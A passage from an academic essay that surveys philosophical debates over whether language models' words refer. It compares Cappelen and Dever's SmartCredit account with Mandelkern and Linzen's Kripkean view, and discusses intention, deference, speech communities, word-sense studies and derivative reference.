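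Chapter 7 of *Making AI Intelligible* suggests what that might be, although its topic is predication, or what makes an output apply a property to something. "Lucie" and "high risk" side by side could be just a list. If only a thinker could combine them into a claim, SmartCredit could not. Cappelen and Dever instead explore a teleofunctional account, which appeals to what the output is for. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan explain the functions of organs by their history. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart is for pumping even when it fails to pump. SmartCredit's ratings may similarly be for sorting borrowers by risk, because its designers built it to do this and training kept the weights that did it well. Unlike tree rings, the ratings would then have a function, and a wrong rating of Lucie would be a failure and not merely an effect of her records.

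Cappelen and Dever do not endorse any of the frameworks they adapt. They use them to show how someone might revise a theory for machines, so a successful objection to the dominant-source principle would not refute their main claim.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, also relies on causal history and function, but applies them to the internal states of language models. It distinguishes five kinds of grounding and treats referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it is about, as the central one. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text have referential grounding through causal-historical relations. They consider training with human feedback important, in which people's preferences between answers shape the model, but allow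 that models can achieve grounding without it in limited domains. People often prefer correct answers, so on this sort of account the feedback gives the model's states a function that involves the world and not just the next word. Mandelkern and Linzen count this account among the closest to theirs, though they ask about the words a model produces and not its internal states. Neither pair claims that models understand language.

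### The two accounts compared

| | Cappelen and Dever (2021) | Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| System | A classifier, SmartCredit | A text generator, such as ChatGPT |
| Source of reference | Training that anchors an output to a property, or the dominant source of stored information | The history of the words in the training text |
| Existing theories | Need revision before they apply | May apply as they stand |
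| Method | Ask which theory gives interpreters most knowledge | Judge who or what people refer to in described cases |
| Conclusion | Outputs have content that external facts explain, but no particular theory is final | Words may refer, if the model has the right link to their history |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of system. The bank could replace SmartCredit's "high risk" with a red light and lose nothing important, because the output's function comes from the training, not from the history of the English words. "Peano" in a language model's output is different, since people had settled whom it names long before anyone built the model, so the missing naming event is a problem only for SmartCredit. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept nearly everything in the book about SmartCredit and still think Kripke's account covers ChatGPT.

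The anchoring account is also hard to apply to text generators. Training penalises SmartCredit for misjudging borrowers, but it penalises a language model, at least at first, for failing to predict the next piece of text. If only this scoring anchored an output, "Peano" would seem to stand for something about which strings follow which, not for a mathematician. A defender could appeal to later training with human feedback, or count the history of the training text as part of the model's own history, which would bring her close to Mandelkern and Linzen. Ostertag describes the book's fifth chapter as an attempt at a "de-anthropocentrized" natural history, and on that description both pairs are looking for a natural history that could ground a model's reference.

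They still differ over Kripke's intention condition, which is a problem for both chatbots and SmartCredit if neither has intentions. Cappelen and Dever would drop the condition for machines, and Cappelen and Max Deutsch have since argued that human speakers don't need to defer either. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a weak version that requires only an implicit intention to go along with other speakers, and they leave open whether models can have that intention. If models turned out to have no intentions, Cappelen and Dever's account would be unaffected, but Mandelkern and Linzen would have to reject even the weak version or look for another way for models' words to refer.

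Cappelen and Dever (2025) later addressed chatbots directly in *Going Whole Hog*, which argues that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They start with what it does, such as answering questions, and infer the rest from connections between mental capacities. Answering a question is evidence of knowledge, and knowledge implies belief. They reject the argument that a model is "just" a device for predicting words, much as they earlier refused to look for SmartCredit's content in its calculations.

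The claim that ChatGPT has a mind goes well beyond the 2021 book, which was meant to explain content without requiring a mind. The claim also weakens one reason for revising Kripke's account of reference. If ChatGPT has intentions, it might intend to keep a word's reference, and Kripke's account could then apply to it unchanged, much as Mandelkern and Linzen suggested.

Even so, Cappelen and Dever seem to want more revision. Stone and Stojnić describe their 2025 position as a call to rethink the philosophy of language completely, so that human-like use of language is no longer at its centre. Stone and Stojnić think this is unnecessary, because a proper theory of human language already covers chatbots without requiring them to have minds. They also attribute "broadly similar conclusions" to Mandelkern and Linzen. That is misleading about the need for revision, on which Mandelkern and Linzen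 disagree with Cappelen and Dever.

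## Must a language model defer to other speakers or belong to their community?

A language model picks up "Peano" from text in which people already used it for Peano. For Kripke that would not be enough, because the receiver of a name must also intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not intend this. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can meet this condition and whether it belongs to a speech community, the group whose shared use of a word fixes what the word refers to when its members use it.

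### How much intention reference requires

Luke's case rules out the most demanding reading of the condition, on which a speaker must intend her word to refer to whatever fits her substantive beliefs. Luke wants to say something true, so he intends to talk about whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. That was Gödel, but Luke refers to Peano. Perhaps a speaker must instead intend to refer to whatever the word's history in her community determines. Most speakers would fail this condition if it required conscious thought about reference and communities, since people seldom think about either when they talk. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore take only an implicit version seriously, on which a speaker somehow represents herself as one of a group and means to go along with its use of the word. A child can do this without being able to say anything coherent about reference.

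Mandelkern and Linzen think ants fail even this weak condition, Luke meets it, and models are a hard case. People readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and a model may have to work out what a writer is trying to communicate to predict her next word. Baggio and Murphy answer that modelling an intention is different from having one, as a detective can work out a thief's plan without planning to steal anything. Others might say that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own.

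Mandelkern and Linzen don't try to settle this question, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, whose words everyone accepts as referring. This is a fair objection to any test that a child would fail, but it doesn't show that models pass the tests that children pass. A toddler who says "dog" also points at the dog and gets annoyed if her father looks the wrong way. Text alone does not provide this kind of evidence of intention.

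Ostertag thinks that anyone who relies on Kripke has to take seriously his condition that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference. Kripke sometimes spoke of a causal connection between a name's first use and its present one, but he avoided causal terms when he described how speakers pass a name on. On Ostertag's reading, a speaker's "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person she learned it from used it for Nixon, and because she intends to use it for the same man. Her intention is part of the explanation, so a model without intentions could not extend the chain of reference. This is a good objection to using Kripke to argue that models' words refer, though reference may not require the intention Kripke asked for.

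Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, borrows the philosopher Emma Borg's distinction between setting up a linguistic convention and following one. People may have needed intentions to set up a convention, but that doesn't mean that everyone who later follows it needs them too. Stone and Stojnić also base the meaning of words on social conventions, and point out that even people's words can mean something different from what they have in mind.

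### Which "bat" does a model mean?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that conventions are not enough, because a speaker's intention has to settle which convention she is following. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so they assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" refers to the animal because of what Sita intended, even though the situation and her listeners' interpretation both support the other meaning.

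The first premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that an output has literal meaning only if its producer has the right intentions. The second is that language models don't have them. These intentions can be implicit and don't require conscious reflection. For example, a speaker named Sita has one concept for bats the animals and another for bats the sports equipment. If her animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal. When she gives someone directions to New York University, she likewise draws on beliefs about trains and stations. They say that a model has only learned which pieces of text tend to follow which, and that it picks the next piece partly at random.

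They also claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of equipment. This is true of older systems such as Word2vec, which gave each word one fixed vector, as Grindrod explains. In a transformer it is true only of the first step, because each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words. In the BERT study that Mandelkern and Linzen cite, the resulting vectors separated a word's senses.

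More recent studies find the same in models that generate text. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, recorded the internal states of three models as they processed a word in two senses, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". The two states were furthest apart in the middle layers. In a second experiment, they copied the state for a word from one sentence into the other and tested whether the model's predictions followed the copied state. For words with unrelated senses, the table gives the share of the ten most likely next words that matched the sentence the state came from.

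| Where the state was swapped | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 34% | 28–34% | 23–24% |
| Middle layers | 77–79% | 73–78% | 66–69% |
| Late layers | 96–97% | 95–96% | 95% |

A late swap replaces nearly everything the prediction depends on, so the figures for the middle layers are more informative. One weakness of the experiment is that these models read from left to right, so in a test sentence such as "The bank of the river was muddy" the state at "bank" can't yet reflect the river. Some of the difference between the states must therefore come from other differences between the sentences. Scott and colleagues checked one alternative in the Llama model and found that changes in word order alone produced less than half the distance.

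Other experiments connect the separation more directly to the context words that indicate a word's sense. Rivière (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, identified attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another) whose attention to these context words rose and fell with the model's ability to tell senses apart. Disabling those heads reduced this ability, particularly in the smaller of the two models tested. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports that when an invented word had two unrelated senses, adding a synonym for one sense moved the models' internal state towards that sense, again mainly in the middle layers. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about "bat" is wrong for every step after the first.

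However, a model can separate two senses of a word without intending either, as it does when it reads "bat" in a user's question. The experiments measure a model's state after it has processed the word, but an intention has to be at work before the word is produced. When a model is about to write "bat", it computes a single probability for that piece of text, and both senses can contribute to it. Usually the earlier text has ruled one of them out, but if a model opens a story with "A bat", nothing may have settled the sense yet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that it would be odd for Sita to say her sentence without having settled which sense she meant. Grindrod mentions one possible remedy, Eliot Michaelson's view that what comes after an utterance can help determine what it referred to. On this view, a later description of a cave could help determine that "bat" referred to an animal.

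Where the earlier text does settle which sense of a word is meant, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account makes it hard to deny that models have something like an implicit intention. They describe such intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and a state specific to the animal sense that leads a model to write "bat" fits much of that description. They would reply that the state represents patterns of text and not animals. But an externalist doesn't need the state to represent animals by itself. The word's history already connects one use of "bat" with animals and another with sports equipment, so the state only has to determine which use the model is continuing. Similarly, if a model that can process images mistook a cricket bat in a photograph for an animal and wrote Sita's sentence, most people would probably call it false for the same reason that hers is false.

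### Do people have to defer?

In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch claim that even human speakers don't need the intention Kripke described. On their view, which they call pure externalism, people can share a word's reference without deferring to experts or anyone else in their community.

Philosophers often credit Putnam with the view that ordinary speakers refer to elms by deferring to experts, and Mandelkern and Linzen present his example this way. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that the word "deference" does not occur in Putnam's paper. Someone who relies on a jeweller to tell her whether a ring is gold learns about gold, but it doesn't follow that the jeweller fixes what her word "gold" refers to. Some leading experts on arthritis may speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how they could fix the reference of an English word.

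Cappelen and Deutsch model their main argument on Kripke's. He showed that people can refer to a man even when they are ignorant or wrong about him, and Cappelen and Deutsch describe people who are ignorant or wrong about deference. Someone who trusts religious gurus over doctors is wrong about who the experts on arthritis are, but she still uses "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. So does someone who wrongly thinks that deferring to a doctor means agreeing with whatever he says. Sometimes there are no experts to defer to. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if it had crashed, people could still have talked about quotation.

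The second half of the paper is about Kripke's own condition, which concerns other speakers rather than experts. In one example, an anarchist called Alfred asks his neighbour about the noise at night and hears that there is a new baby, Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and trained himself never to form the intention to preserve a name's reference. When he later complains that Alpha makes a ruckus at night, he is plainly complaining about the baby. Cappelen and Deutsch also imagine a linguist who thinks the idea of reference is incoherent and so never intends to preserve it.

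Kripke introduced the condition to handle names that acquire new bearers, as in the aardvark example. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that the example shows at most that an intention to rename something can break the chain, not that each speaker needs a further intention to continue it. A missing intention also doesn't explain how "Madagascar" came to refer to the island, since the travellers responsible were confused about local use and did not decide to depart from it.

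The reply about the aardvark seems right, and it helps the case for models, because a model that simply repeats "Peano" has not renamed anything. Alfred is a less convincing case. He refuses to have a certain thought about reference, but Mandelkern and Linzen already consider that thought too much to ask. He still learned "Alpha" from his neighbour, formed a concept of the child and uses the name to express what he thinks about her, which is implicit deference by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard. Cappelen and Deutsch anticipate the suggestion that deference consists in behaviour, and stipulate that Alfred will avoid whatever behaviour anyone proposes. But if the proposed behaviour is continuing to use "Alpha" for the child his neighbour mentioned, he can't avoid it and still be an example of someone who refers to her.

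Everyone in these examples also has a mind. Cappelen and Deutsch accept that speakers' beliefs and intentions play some part in reference, and deny only that philosophers can reduce that part to a neat list of requirements. Saying that something with no beliefs or intentions could refer is a further step.

Cappelen and Dever's anthropocentric abstraction removes the intention only for machines, whereas Cappelen and Deutsch think it never belonged in the theory, even for people. If they are right, Kripke's account needs correcting regardless of machines, and no abstraction is needed on this point. This would support Mandelkern and Linzen's view that theories of human reference can cover models largely as they stand.

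### Membership of a speech community

Even if a model needs no particular intention to refer with a word, it may still have to belong to a community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that models belong is that models converse in apparently ordinary ways. They also consider whether a member must be ready to draw the inferences that other members draw, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That requirement would not exclude models, since they are best at learning connections between words. Because its training text is so varied, a model might even belong to many communities at once.

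Baggio and Murphy think that models would be highly atypical members of a linguistic community, because they can't form intentions or locate themselves in social and physical space. They compare a model to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games that seems to belong to a linguistic community only because its voice comes from recordings of someone long dead. They are right that "here" and "us" depend on the speaker's physical and social position. It is less clear why "Peano" should, since Luke's message would refer to Peano even if Luke had no idea where he was. A chatbot also has a social position of a sort, since people ask it questions, correct it and repeat what it tells them.

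Baggio and Murphy suggest that the character a model simulates, such as a helpful assistant, is a better candidate for membership than the model itself, because users talk to the character. An assistant's statements about electrons are about real electrons, whereas readers can judge what a character in a science fiction novel says about them only by the standards of the novel's world. Baggio and Murphy still doubt that the assistant can refer, because it lacks the mental structures that connect people's words to the world. Their suggestion also leaves the problem of intention unsolved. When a character in a novel mentions London, the name refers to London because the novelist used it that way. If the model has no intentions, the assistant has no author who uses names in this way.

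Membership may also come in degrees. Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's later theory, on which a community maintains a practice of using a name and a shared body of information about its bearer. "Producers" deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information. "Consumers" use the name by relying on what producers have supplied, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. They use names as fully as other consumers do, but depend on people to keep the names connected to things. This describes a text-only model better than either full membership or none. But Grindrod has to drop Evans's requirement that a speaker intend to take part in a particular naming practice, which serves mainly to settle whom she means when several people share a name.

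### Meaning without membership

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer an account of reference that requires neither intentions nor membership in a community of speakers. Suppose a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare, flies into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference, because the word on the copy refers only thanks to the biographer's use of it.

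Models often write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new sentence can inherit its meaning. A program that copied single words at random from human text would produce words that refer, but if they happened to line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result would be a fluke and not a meaningful sentence. A program that replaced the name in a human sentence with another name from its data could produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence would be new and false, but it would be meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of what a person wrote.

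Lederman and Mahowald think the preserved feature for language models is intelligibility. Grammar would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Their rough test is to ask what a model would produce if it were trained on different text. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

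Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning but deny that models preserve it. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's writings had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive to these patterns and not to intelligibility.

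They are probably right about the two models, but the same is true of photocopiers. A copy of an English* book could look exactly like a copy of an English one, and each would keep the meaning of its original. The people who write English* also understand it, so the example changes what the words mean without making them less intelligible. An externalist would expect the two models' words to differ in reference even though the models are identical inside, just as "water" refers to different things on Earth and Twin Earth. The example does show that statistical patterns cause what happens inside a model. Lederman and Mahowald can accept this, because they hold that a copier's mechanism doesn't matter as long as it reliably preserves the right features.

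More importantly, a photocopied "bat" has one original, while a model's "bat" draws on a vast number of earlier uses in both senses, so something has to determine which of those uses give it its meaning. Evidence that models separate the two senses is useful here, even if separating them doesn't amount to intending one.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain, because there is no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him.

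The reference might come from the user, who wants the name to stand for whoever fits the description. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt. The reference might instead come from the model's designers, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text. Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to readers more promising, but then it is hard to explain why marks the wind leaves in sand don't refer.

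A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, on this view, invented names are evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. Someone who rejects interpretationism could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. The other words in GPT-4's description could still have derivative reference, and a reader could work out from them that the man was Robespierre.
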